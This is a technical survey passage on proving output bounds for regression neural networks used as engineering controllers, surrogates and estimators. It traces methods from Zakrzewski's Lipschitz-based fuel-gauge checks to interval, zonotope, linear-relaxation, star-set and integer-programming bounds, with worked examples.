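# Output-range verification for regression models and learned estimators in engineering

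## What it means to verify a continuous output

Output-range verification means proving mathematically that a neural network's numerical output stays within stated limits for every input in a given region, not only for the inputs that were tested. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure fits to data. Suppose a network reads ten sensors on a machine and commands a valve that must always stay between 20% and 90% open. Engineers do build such controllers. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2021) trained one in simulation and then used it to operate the control valves of a test bench, where pressurized nitrogen flowed through a research combustion chamber without burning. *Nonlinear Control of an Expander-Bleed Rocket Engine using Reinforcement Learning* (Oschwald, 2021) describes a controller for the LUMEN rocket engine that adjusts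 up to six valves to move the chamber pressure between 40 and 80 bar while meeting several boundary conditions. *Towards a Training-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Based Control Approach for the LUMEN Engine* (2026) reports that training can be unstable even with very few valves.

### Why a million passed tests are not a proof

The obvious way to check the valve limits is to run the network on a great many inputs and look at the commands. A deliberately simple network shows how this can go wrong. Scale each of the ten readings to lie between 0 and 1, call their sum s, and let the valve opening in percent be

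f(x) = 30 + 5·max(s, 0) + 20·max(s − 9, 0).

When s is below 9, the last term is zero and the command lies between 30 and 75. Above 9, the command rises five times as fast. It crosses the 90% limit at s = 9.6 and reaches 100% when all ten readings are at their maximum.

A test might draw a million random inputs, with each reading independent of the others and uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that a single draw has s above 9.6 is 0.4¹⁰/10!, or about 3 in 100 billion, so the test has roughly one chance in 35,000 of finding the fault. There is a three-in-four chance that no draw has s above 9. In that case the highest command recorded is at most 75%, which looks like a comfortable margin. The weights are ordinary. The fault may not stay rare in service, because readings that were independent in the test may all rise together when the machine overheats, which is when the valve limit matters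 most.

If n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a million trials, that bound is three in a million. A controller that issues ten commands a second issues a million in about 28 hours, so a failure rate at the bound would mean a bad command about every nine hours on average. Even this bound holds only if the inputs in service follow the same distribution as the test inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that testing cannot rule out the remaining failures because the input space is effectively infinite and nobody can check every point.

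ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses a table that scores each possible turn advisory in each of 120 million situations. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) replaced the table with neural networks that need about a thousandth of the storage. They tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and improved versions in 10 million. The final networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, but Julian and colleagues wrote that simulations were not enough to guarantee correct behavior in all possible states.

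In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined an early neural version of the system by working backward from collisions to the situations that lead to them. They usually found a failure within a minute, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that only flies straight. They then tried random simulation, in a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch found 17.07 collisions on average. With the vertical separation changing, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches found none. Random simulation was also misleading about which speeds were dangerous. In the changing-altitude case, no simulated collision involved an own-aircraft speed above 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.

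### Surrogates, estimators and controllers

The valve network is a regression network, which means it outputs one or more continuous quantities with physical units. A classification network instead assigns its input to one of a fixed list of categories. Engineers use regression networks in three main roles.

A surrogate model is a fast learned substitute for a slower simulation or table. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) studied one at Airbus that takes 216 loads on an aircraft structure and returns 81 stresses. The physics simulation it replaces is too slow for routine use across a fleet, and the surrogate is meant to let an airline plan maintenance around how each aircraft has actually been used. Before formal methods were introduced, Airbus checked the stability of such models by sampling at random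 around known data points. Ducoffe and colleagues found that this sampling was incomplete and required a lot of computation because the models have so many inputs.

A learned estimator uses sensor readings to infer a quantity that nobody measures directly. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019), a network takes a 32-by-32-pixel picture of a road and estimates how far the camera is from the centerline and at what angle it points.

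The valve network is a controller, whose output acts on a machine. A network can be both a surrogate and a controller, as in ACAS Xu, where the networks replace a table and their outputs determine when the aircraft turns.

### The definitions

The same mathematics serves all of these models. A feedforward network passes its input x through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Layer i takes the vector zᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes

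zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ·zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), starting from z₀ = x,

where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ a vector of constants and σ a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. In a ReLU network σ is max(z, 0), applied to each entry separately. The last layer of a regression network usually leaves σ out, so that the output can take any value. The ten-sensor example is a ReLU network with two neurons in its one hidden layer. Each neuron sums the readings, one of them subtracts 9, and the output layer multiplies the results by 5 and 20 and adds 30. Since each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, the whole function consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise linear (strictly, piecewise affine), and many verification methods depend on this structure.

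The input region X is the set of inputs that the proof covers, and the proof gives no assurance for inputs outside it. X is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. It can also be a polytope, a region defined by linear inequalities, which is useful when the inputs are physically related. The choice of X can determine whether the output limit holds. If the engineer knows that the ten readings can never add up to more than 9.5 and adds this constraint to X, the highest valve command falls to 87.5%, which is within the limit.

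A specification pairs X with a set Y of acceptable outputs and requires f(x) to lie in Y for every x in X. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) expresses the output condition as g(f(x)) > 0, where g maps the output to a single number. For the valve, g(y) can be the smaller of y − 20 and 90 − y. This value is positive exactly when the command lies strictly between the limits, and its absolute value is the distance to the nearer limit.

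A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. In the valve network, ten readings of 1 are a counterexample. Running the network once is enough to confirm this, but not to prove that the limits hold for every input in X. Verification programs therefore usually search for a counterexample, and they prove the specification if they can show that none exists, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains.

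The reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network gives on X, and the specification holds exactly when this set lies inside Y. The output range is the smallest interval that contains every output, which for the valve network runs from 30 to 100. An exact range can be costly to compute. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore ask for an interval from ℓ to u that contains every output and overshoots the true minimum and maximum by no more than a tolerance δ:

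ℓ ≤ min f(x) ≤ ℓ + δ and u − δ ≤ max f(x) ≤ u, over all x in X.

The tolerance δ has to be smaller than the margin the engineer hopes to prove. If the true maximum is 89.5% and δ is 1 percentage point, the method may return 90.5%, which does not establish whether the output stays within the 90% limit.

When a model has several outputs, giving a separate range for each can lose information about how they vary together. For example, if two valves open to 20 + 70t and 90 − 70t percent as t goes from 0 to 1, each has an output range from 20 to 90. These ranges allow both valves to be 90% open at once, but the two openings always add up to 110. Checking a rule about the total flow through both valves requires the reachable set, or at least a bound on the sum.

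Liu and colleagues also give two criteria for judging a verification method, soundness and completeness. A sound method never declares a false property proven. A complete method, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Most of the practical difficulty lies in getting useful answers while keeping the method sound.

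A small change to the valve network shows how a sound method can fail to prove something true. Changing the weight 20 to −20 makes the command 30 + 5·max(s, 0) − 20·max(s − 9, 0), whose true range of 30 to 75 is within the limits. A quick method might bound the two neurons separately, find that one lies between 0 and 10 and the other between 0 and 1, and combine the worst cases into an interval from 10 to 80. The command could reach 10 only if s were 0 for one neuron and 10 for the other, which is impossible, but the method ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same s. Its interval is an over-approximation, which contains every real output along with some impossible ones. This interval proves that the command stays below the upper limit of 90%, but it extends below the lower limit of 20%, so the method should report "unknown" for that limit rather than "violated".

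Complete methods exist for ReLU networks. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows how to translate such a network, together with any specification made of linear inequalities, into a logic in which an algorithm can always determine whether a statement is true. However, Dutta and colleagues note that proving even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponentially long in the worst case. In practice, a complete method runs under a time limit, and if the limit expires, it too returns no answer. The proofs also assume exact real numbers, while computers round, and Bak and Tran warn that rounding can make some verification programs unsound.

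### Range, accuracy and the safety of the whole system

A range proof shows only that an output stays within given bounds. It is easy to mistake for a stronger guarantee, but it is often just what an engineer needs. *AMITE* (2020) gives the example of a network whose acceleration commands must never exceed certain values while its inputs stay in a restricted domain. Dutta and colleagues mention commands that push a car's throttle beyond its rated limits or lock a robotic arm. The check is particularly direct for controllers, because the network's output is the signal the machine receives. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) uses this check to verify limits on the control signal.

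But a network that commands 50% whatever the sensors read would satisfy the valve specification. To prove that a network is accurate, one must show that its output lies within some tolerance of the true value for every input in X. That requires knowing the true values, and usually nobody does, which is why the network is needed. Yang and Rinard avoid this problem by starting from camera positions, for which they know the true offset and have a formula for the resulting image. They take every position within about two meters of the centerline and 60 degrees either way, and divide these positions into small tiles. Within a tile, the true offset lies between some l and u. They then draw a box around all the images that the tile can produce and bound the network's output on that box between l′ and u′. The error anywhere in the tile is at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′.

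If the true offset in a tile ranges from 10 to 12 and the network's output ranges from 9 to 12.5, the error is at most 3. Even a perfect network would get a bound of 2 on this tile, because the method compares intervals rather than individual values, and only smaller tiles reduce that bound. The guarantee also depends on the image formula, which describes an idealized road with lines of fixed width and brightness, so it does not cover a photograph with a shadow across the road. An accuracy proof therefore contains a range proof for each tile and a model of the world, which a plain range proof does not need.

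Proving a property of a network's output does not prove that the whole system is safe, as Bak and Tran stress. One well-known property of the ACAS Xu networks requires a turn command whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, but it covers only a single run of the network. Whether the aircraft escapes also depends on how it responds to the turn and on what the networks command in the seconds that follow. In one of the collisions Bak and Tran report, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system ordered a turn that brought it back. The valve could fail in the same way. Every command could stay within the limits of 20% and 90%, and the machine could still overheat because the valve was at 30% when it should have been at 80%. A command outside the limits does not always cause an accident either, since a mechanical stop may keep the valve from following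 it.

Reasoning about the system requires studying the closed loop, which is the controller and the machine together over time. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) observes that much of the recent formal work had treated networks in isolation. Range proofs are still useful for studying the closed loop. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues combine the range of a controller's output with a model of the machine to work out which states the two can reach together.

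The discussion so far takes the set Y as given. The valve example came with limits of 20% and 90%, but somebody has to choose the limits for a stress, a fuel level or a camera angle, and a proof can be no better than the limits it starts from. Every kind of specification in this field therefore raises the question of where Y comes from. Most published verification work concerns classifiers, and the property it studies most is local robustness, which requires that small changes to a given input leave the label unchanged. A stress or a valve opening has no label to preserve, and its value normally changes at least a little whenever the input does. A second question is therefore how a specification for a continuous quantity differs from the requirement that a label stay the same.

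## 2001 to 2010: proving a network matches a look-up table

Some of the earliest guaranteed bounds for regression networks were on the difference between a network's output and a look-up table that engineers already trusted. The network had to reproduce the table to within a stated error for every input. Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer at the aerospace company Goodrich in Vermont, developed the method with aircraft fuel gauges in mind.

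### Why a fuel gauge needs a large table

The mass of fuel on board largely determines how far an aircraft can fly, but no sensor measures that mass directly. *Liquid Gauging Using Sensor Fusion and Data Fusion* (Hess, Walker and colleagues, 2000) describes a system that calculates the mass from ultrasonic echo times, pressure, temperature and acceleration. Conventional gauges locate the surface of the fuel, convert its position to a volume and multiply by the density. The conversion to volume is awkward because the surface tilts as the aircraft maneuvers and the tanks have complicated shapes with structures inside them.

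A look-up table stores a function's values at the points of a regular grid and interpolates between them. In one of Zakrzewski's examples, the table takes three numbers describing the fuel surface and returns the quantity of fuel. Each additional input multiplies the size of the table. With 21 grid points per input, a table needs 9,261 entries for three inputs and about 4.1 million for five. A network with n inputs and one hidden layer of p neurons needs only np + 2p + 1 stored numbers, or 141 for five inputs and 20 neurons.

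Certification was the obstacle to using neural networks in flight, because regulators examine new flight software very closely before they approve it. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, wrote that a reputation for unpredictability had kept neural networks out of safety-critical uses. Engineers mostly relied on testing. A NASA report by Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, advises them to fix the weights after training, run the network on separate test data, record the smallest, largest and average errors, and look for unexpected jumps between the known data points, though none of these checks amounts to a proof.

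Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, sets out the full procedure and starts by separating training from use. Training may be unpredictable, but once the weights are fixed, the network is an ordinary function that always gives the same output for the same input, as a look-up table does. A table's output range is also easy to read off. An interpolated value never lies outside the range of the entries at the corners of its cell, so the table's largest and smallest entries bound every output. Inspecting a network's weights doesn't reveal such bounds, but Zakrzewski argued that if a calculation could supply them, certifying the network would be equivalent to certifying the table, which the industry already knew how to do.

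### Bounding the error between grid points

The network is denoted f and the table φ. The input region is a box. Table software normally replaces a reading outside the box with a nearby point inside it, and the network's software can do the same, so that the proof covers every input the network receives.

The method divides the box into small cells that match or subdivide the table's grid, and computes the error f − φ at every corner. Checking the corners alone is ordinary testing, so to prove the result the method also bounds how much the error can change between them.

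A Lipschitz constant provides such a limit. It is a number K for which

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K·‖v − z‖

for any two inputs v and z, where ‖v − z‖ is the distance between them. For a network with one hidden layer, one of Zakrzewski's formulas computes it directly from the weights:

K = γ′ · Σₖ |wₖ|·‖Wₖ‖.

Here Wₖ is the list of weights into hidden neuron k, wₖ is the weight from that neuron to the output, and γ′ is the steepest slope of the activation function. It is 1/4 for the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and 1 for the hyperbolic tangent. The formula adds the neurons' contributions as if every neuron were at its steepest point and moved the output in the same direction, so K is often larger than necessary. Recomputing K for each cell gives smaller values, because few neurons reach their steepest point inside any one small cell.

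With K in hand, bounding the network's output is easy. Every output in a cell lies within K·D of the mean of the corner values, where D is the largest average distance that a point in the cell can have from the corners. Bounding the error against the table takes more care, since the network and the table may both be steep while the gap between them hardly changes. Zakrzewski therefore works with the slope of the gap itself. For every x in a cell,

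ē + Gmin·D − ½(c₁ + c₂)·S ≤ f(x) − φ(x) ≤ ē + Gmax·D + ½(c₁ + c₂)·S.

Here ē is the mean error at the corners, and Gmin and Gmax are the smallest and largest slopes of the error when moving from a corner into the cell. The constants c₁ and c₂ limit how fast the slopes of the network and the table can change, and S is the largest average squared distance from the corners. The lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound over all the cells hold for the whole box.

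Suppose the only input is the depth of the fuel, and consider the cell from 40 to 50 cm. The table gives 480 kg at 40 cm and 600 kg at 50 cm, and rises by 12 kg per centimeter in between. The network gives 482 and 602 kg, so its error is 2 kg at both ends. Its slope is 12.4 kg per centimeter at 40 cm and 11.6 at 50 cm. Suppose also that the network's weights imply that its slope is at most 13 kg per centimeter and changes by at most 0.1 for each centimeter of depth. The engineer wants to prove that the error never exceeds 5 kg.

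In one dimension, a point's average distance from the two ends of its cell is always half the cell's width, here 5 cm. The network's output therefore lies within 13 × 5 = 65 kg of 542 kg, which gives a reasonable range of 477 to 607 kg. The same reasoning gives an error bound too loose to be useful, because the difference between the network and the table could grow by up to 12 + 13 = 25 kg per centimeter, allowing an error of 127 kg.

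The inequality gives much better bounds. The error grows by 0.4 kg per centimeter moving into the cell from either end, so Gmin and Gmax are both 0.4. The average squared distance is at most (0² + 10²)/2 = 50. Since the table is a straight line within the cell, c₂ is zero. The upper bound is 2 + 0.4 × 5 + ½ × 0.1 × 50 = 6.5 kg, and the lower bound is 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5 kg.

An upper bound of 6.5 kg neither proves nor refutes the 5 kg requirement, so smaller cells are needed. Suppose that at 45 cm the network's error is 3 kg and its slope equals the table's. If the cell is split there, each half has a mean corner error of 2.5 kg, a D of 2.5, an S of 12.5 and inward slopes of 0 and 0.4. The upper bound in each half falls to 2.5 + 1 + 0.625 = 4.125 kg, which proves the requirement for every depth between 40 and 50 cm.

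Zakrzewski left rounding errors to the certification process. The calculation also relies on smooth activation functions. The slope of a ReLU network jumps at each kink, so no constant limits how fast the slope changes, and only the cruder bound based on K still applies.

Taking the specification from a table gives a much stronger result than a plain range proof because the acceptable outputs change with the input. They move from 475–485 kg at 40 cm to 595–605 kg at 50 cm, so a network that always reported 500 kg would fail. The engineer only has to choose the tolerance. However, any mistake in the table becomes part of the specification, so the proof won't detect it.

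### An estimator with noisy sensors

A network can also replace more of the gauge by estimating the fuel mass directly from the sensor readings. Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, extended the method to this case, where there is no table from sensor readings to fuel mass to compare the network against. Several sensors respond to the same fuel, so their readings move together and the possible combinations do not fill a box. With noise, two different amounts of fuel can also produce the same readings, which then have no single correct output.

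Zakrzewski's solution was to start from the physical state of the tank. The patent's example uses two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. These can vary independently, so their allowed values do form a box. For each state x, a computer simulation supplies both the ideal sensor readings ψ(x) and the true fuel mass φ(x). The network receives ψ(x) + ζ, where ζ is the sensor error, and the difference between its estimate and the truth satisfies

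|f(ψ(x) + ζ) − φ(x)| ≤ K·‖ζ‖ + |f(ψ(x)) − φ(x)|.

The last term compares two known functions on a box, so the method of cells applies again. The term K·‖ζ‖ bounds the error added by noise. If two scaled readings can be wrong by at most 0.03 and 0.04, then ‖ζ‖ is at most 0.05, and a network with K = 100 kg per unit could be off by a further 5 kg. Finer cells do not reduce this bound. Yang and Rinard's later proof for the road camera also starts from known states.

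This is a worst-case bound, and adding redundant sensors does not tighten it. For a network that averages m sensors, each wrong by at most b, K is 1/√m, but ‖ζ‖ can be as large as b√m, so the noise term is b for any m. Independent errors would partly cancel in practice, but the bound also covers errors that all have the same sign, as they might if the sensors shared a fault.

The specification now also assumes that the true state lies in the box, the noise stays within its stated limits, and the simulation describes the real tank. If engineers doubt the simulated readings, they can widen the noise limits to cover the modeling error as well, but this loosens the bound on the fuel mass. Wider limits do not help if the simulation's figure for the true mass is wrong. Zakrzewski accepted that certifying such an estimator may require certifying the simulation and the physical sensors too.

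Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, applied Lipschitz bounds to networks built from polynomials, again as replacements for look-up tables. A logistic neuron has a maximum slope that holds everywhere, but x² keeps getting steeper as x grows, so it has a Lipschitz constant only on a bounded region. The paper's methods formed the basis of a software tool that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then qualifying for use on flight-control networks.

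### Random samples when the grid is too large

The weakness of a uniform grid is its size. Dividing each of five inputs into 20 intervals gives 20⁵ = 3.2 million cells, which is manageable. Zakrzewski (2004) calculates how the time needed grows as inputs are added, assuming a computer that makes 20 million evaluations a second. The calculation appears in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, a patent application that goes back to a March 2003 filing.

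| Inputs | Cells | Grid points | Time to evaluate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | 4.08 million | 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.02 × 10¹³ | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

A network that reads the last ten values of two signals has twenty inputs, which is not unusual. Avionics engineers have recently returned to dividing up the input box, but a uniform grid still takes too much computation in high dimensions.

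Zakrzewski's alternative was to test random inputs and calculate what a clean result is worth. Let p be the probability that a random input breaks the specification. The chance that M independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)ᴹ. If p is at least ε, this chance is at most (1 − ε)ᴹ. To make it no larger than a small number δ, choose M so that

(1 − ε)ᴹ ≤ δ, which means M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) ≈ (1/ε)·ln(1/δ).

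After M tests without a violation, the engineer can say with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is below ε. Setting δ to 0.05 makes ln(1/δ) about 3, which gives the bound of 3/n for n clean trials. With ε and δ both at one in a million, M is 13.8 million. With both at one in a billion, M is 20.7 billion, which takes less than six hours if each test takes a microsecond. M does not depend on the number of inputs, although a larger network takes longer to run.

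The formula needs so few samples because it covers only tests that find no violations. A general statistical bound, which allows for any number of violations, would need about 10¹⁹ samples for the one-in-a-billion case. At the same speed, that would take more than 300,000 years on one processor.

Even so, a clean test is weaker than a proof, because it bounds how often violations occur without ruling them out. The 20.7-billion-sample test would pass the faulty valve network from the previous section about 55% of the time. The conclusion that the network's failure probability is below one in a billion would be correct, since the true figure is about 3 in 100 billion, but the valve could still exceed its limit.

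The result also holds only if the samples follow the same distribution as the inputs in flight. The value δ is the maximum probability that a network with a failure probability of ε or more would pass the test, not the probability that this particular network is bad. Calculating that second probability requires a prior assumption about how good such networks usually are. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the expected failure probability after M samples without a failure is 1/(M + 2).

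Aviation requirements make the sample sizes even larger. A typical limit for a safety-critical system is one failure in a billion flight hours. A network that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour, so the allowed probability of failure per run is only about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The patent application gives a figure ten times as large, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Supporting the smaller bound with δ at one in a billion takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ samples, or more than 20 years at a microsecond each. Zakrzewski pointed out that later processing may filter out a single bad value, which would relax the requirement. But inputs a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, so bad outputs are likely to occur several in a row.

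Zakrzewski nevertheless thought regulators should accept the method, because the model that engineers check a network against only approximates the aircraft, and a little more uncertainty changes the amount of risk without adding a new kind. This is a fair argument for the estimator, whose reference is a simulation, but it is less persuasive for a table replacement with few inputs, where a full proof is practical. Random testing can also handle cases that the grid method cannot, such as a controller for which nobody knows the ideal command, because each simulated run only has to be classed as a success or a failure.

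### A robot arm and a staircase approximation

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella applied a software verification approach to output limits. They believed that nobody had formally verified this kind of learned model before, and they did not cite Zakrzewski. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) treats their paper as the starting point of the field.

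Their network takes the six joint angles of a PUMA 500 industrial robot arm and predicts the position of its tip along one axis. It has three hidden neurons with logistic activation. They trained it on 141 examples from a simulator, all with the tip within 0.35 m of the center of the workspace, the region they considered safe. They wanted to prove that the prediction stays between −0.35 and 0.35 m for every combination of joint angles in the input box.

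The logistic function is hard for automated solvers to handle, so Pulina and Tacchella replaced it with a series of boxes. They divided a neuron's input into steps of width p. The function's slope is never more than 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 across a step, and a box of that height contains the curve. With p = 0.5, the box from 0 to 0.5 covers outputs from 0.5 to 0.625, while the real curve climbs from 0.5 to about 0.622. Linear constraints can describe the resulting "abstract" network, which returns an interval that always contains the real network's output.

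The solver HySAT then searches for a small box of joint angles on which the abstract network can break the limits. If it finds none, the real network is also safe. If it finds one, the program runs the real network at the box's midpoint. A violation there is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise, the abstract network's violation may be due to the coarse staircase, so the program divides p by 1.1 and tries again.

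The network failed the intended limits of ±0.35 m and the looser limits of ±0.45 and ±0.55 m, so some joint angles produce a prediction at least 20 cm outside the safe region. The tightest limits that Pulina and Tacchella could prove were ±0.575 m, after 11 rounds and about six seconds of computing. Conventional testing had given little warning of such large errors. When they held out each training example in turn, the typical error was 2.4 cm and the largest was 12.3 cm.

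Unlike Zakrzewski's limits, these form one fixed interval based on the region that the training examples came from, so a network could output −0.3 m when the correct value is 0.3 m and still pass. A perfectly accurate network could also fail, if some joint angles in the input box really do take the arm beyond 0.35 m. Comparing the network with the simulator at every input, as Zakrzewski compared a network with a table, would avoid both problems, but it would require bounds on how fast the simulated position can change.

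Pulina and Tacchella used the simulator to improve the network. They took an input that had caused a false alarm, added it to the training data with its true position and trained again. One such example brought the provable limits down to ±0.40 m, and a second brought them to ±0.355 m. Random extra examples helped less. An automatic version, which used the network's own output in place of the true position, reached ±0.45 m. They had no theory to explain the improvement, and adding an example sometimes made it impossible to prove limits that had held before.

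Greater precision took far more computing time, even for this tiny network. HySAT proved the loose limits of ±0.65 m in 0.13 seconds with steps of 0.5, 30 seconds with steps of 0.05, and about 27 hours with steps of 0.005.

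## 2017 to 2021: algorithms that bound a network's output

Pulina and Tacchella's network had only three hidden neurons. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved output limits for networks with 300, and a year later Dutta and colleagues bounded the output of one with 6,845. ReLU networks, which had become common by then, made much of this possible. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a solver can represent it exactly, without a staircase approximation. The remaining difficulty is that each neuron can be on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero, and over a wide input region many neurons can be either.

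The methods of this period differ mainly in how they treat these undecided neurons. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare them:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between −1 and 2.

When x is below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only ReLU(x) is on and the output is x. Above 1, both are on and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. The exact output range is therefore 0 to 1. From here on, a₁ stands for ReLU(x) and a₂ for ReLU(x − 1).

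### Bounds from a single pass

Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper limit through the network. As x runs from −1 to 2, a₁ lies between 0 and 2. The other neuron's input, x − 1, runs from −2 to 1, so a₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between −1 (the smallest a₁ minus the largest a₂) and 2 (the largest a₁ minus the smallest a₂). This takes little more computation than running the network twice. However, the method treats the two neurons as independent, as in the valve example, and Liu and colleagues note that its bounds are usually very loose. Zakrzewski's Lipschitz bound is even looser on this example. With K = 2 and an average distance of 1.5 from the ends, it gives 0.5 ± 3, or −2.5 to 3.5.

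A zonotope preserves some of the dependency between neurons. It is a set of points that starts from a center and adds fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Here x = 0.5 + 1.5e, with e between −1 and 1. Weighted sums keep this form exactly, but a ReLU does not. The method therefore encloses the graph of an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new coefficient for the position between them. If the neuron's input z runs from l to u, both lines have slope u/(u − l). The lower one passes through the origin and the upper one through the graph's two endpoints. This gives

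a₁ = 2/3 + e + e₁/3 and a₂ = 1/6 + e/2 + e₂/3,

so f = 1/2 + e/2 + e₁/3 − e₂/3. Half of the shared term e has canceled, and the output lies within 7/6 of 1/2, between −2/3 and 5/3.

Linear relaxation drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe the widely used form of it, CROWN. The upper line still joins the endpoints of the graph, but the lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. For the two neurons,

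α₁x ≤ a₁ ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) and α₂(x − 1) ≤ a₂ ≤ (1/3)(x + 1).

An upper bound on f combines the upper line for a₁ with the lower line for a₂:

f(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) − α₂(x − 1).

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its largest value is at one end of the region. It equals 2α₂ at x = −1 and 2 − α₂ at x = 2. With α₂ at 0 or 1, the larger of these is 2, which is no better than interval arithmetic. The upper bound is lowest when the two values are equal, at α₂ = 2/3, which gives 4/3. Similarly, the lower bound f(x) ≥ α₁x − (1/3)(x + 1) equals −α₁ at x = −1 and 2α₁ − 1 at x = 2. These are equal at α₁ = 1/3, which gives −1/3. The output therefore lies between −1/3 and 4/3.

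In a deep network, CROWN works backward from the output. At each layer it replaces every neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that multiplies it, until only a linear function of the inputs remains. It also needs limits l and u for every neuron, which come first from interval arithmetic and then from further backward passes. A variant, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient descent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point without losing soundness.

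### Splitting the region

No choice of slopes does better than −1/3 to 4/3 over the whole region. Smaller regions give tighter bounds because fewer neurons are undecided. If the region is cut at 0 and 1, no neuron is undecided in any piece:

- From −1 to 0, both neurons are off, so f = 0.
- From 0 to 1, a₁ = x and a₂ = 0, so f = x, which runs from 0 to 1.
- From 1 to 2, a₁ = x and a₂ = x − 1, so f = 1.

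Together the pieces give the exact range. The last piece also shows why carrying linear expressions in x matters. With plain intervals, a₁ lies between 1 and 2 and a₂ between 0 and 1, so f could be anywhere from 0 to 2. Cutting this piece into ten narrows the bounds to 0.9 and 1.1, but no number of cuts makes them both exactly 1.

The table compares three limits that an engineer might want to prove. All of them hold for the real network.

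| Method | Output lies between | Proves −0.7 to 1.7 | Proves −0.4 to 1.4 | Proves −0.1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 and 2 | no | no | no |
| Zonotope | −2/3 and 5/3 | yes | no | no |
| Linear relaxation, best slopes | −1/3 and 4/3 | yes | yes | no |
| Cuts at 0 and 1, plain intervals | 0 and 2 | no | no | no |
| Cuts at 0 and 1, linear expressions | 0 and 1 | yes | yes | yes |

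The exact star-set method does the splitting one neuron at a time. A star set resembles a zonotope, but its coefficients can be subject to any linear constraints, so it can describe a region that a ReLU has cut. The method starts with one star for the whole input region. At a₁ it splits the star into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, and at a₂ it splits the x ≥ 0 part again at x = 1. The three resulting stars are the three pieces above. In the worst case the number of stars doubles at every undecided neuron. An approximate version keeps a single star and encloses each ReLU between the upper line and the two lower lines a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. On the example it gives −1/3 to 4/3, the same range as the best slopes give.

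Zonotopes and stars have the further advantage of describing how a network's outputs vary together. For the two valves that open to 20 + 70t and 90 − 70t percent, the outputs share the coefficient t, so the bound on their sum is exactly 110. *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) notes that the verification tool NNV offers zonotopes, stars and general polyhedra, but that operations on general polyhedra take so much computation that they are limited to small problems.

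Branch and bound computes bounds, splits any region where they are too loose, and repeats. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, an early example for neural networks. ReluVal carries linear expressions in the inputs where it can and uses plain intervals elsewhere. When the bounds are inconclusive, it uses the network's gradients to estimate which input influences the output most, then halves that input's range. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, it was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. It also proved within four hours a property that Reluplex had not settled in five days. A successor, Neurify, replaced the plain intervals with linear relaxation, which made it about 20 times faster than ReluVal on average, according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018). For one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex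 took 23,213 seconds, ReluVal 217 and Neurify 21.

### Exact ranges by integer programming

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) leaves the splitting to a general-purpose optimizer. It maximizes or minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For a neuron with input z and output a, the encoding that Dutta and colleagues use adds a variable t that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

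a ≥ z, a ≤ z + M·t, a ≥ 0, a ≤ M·(1 − t).

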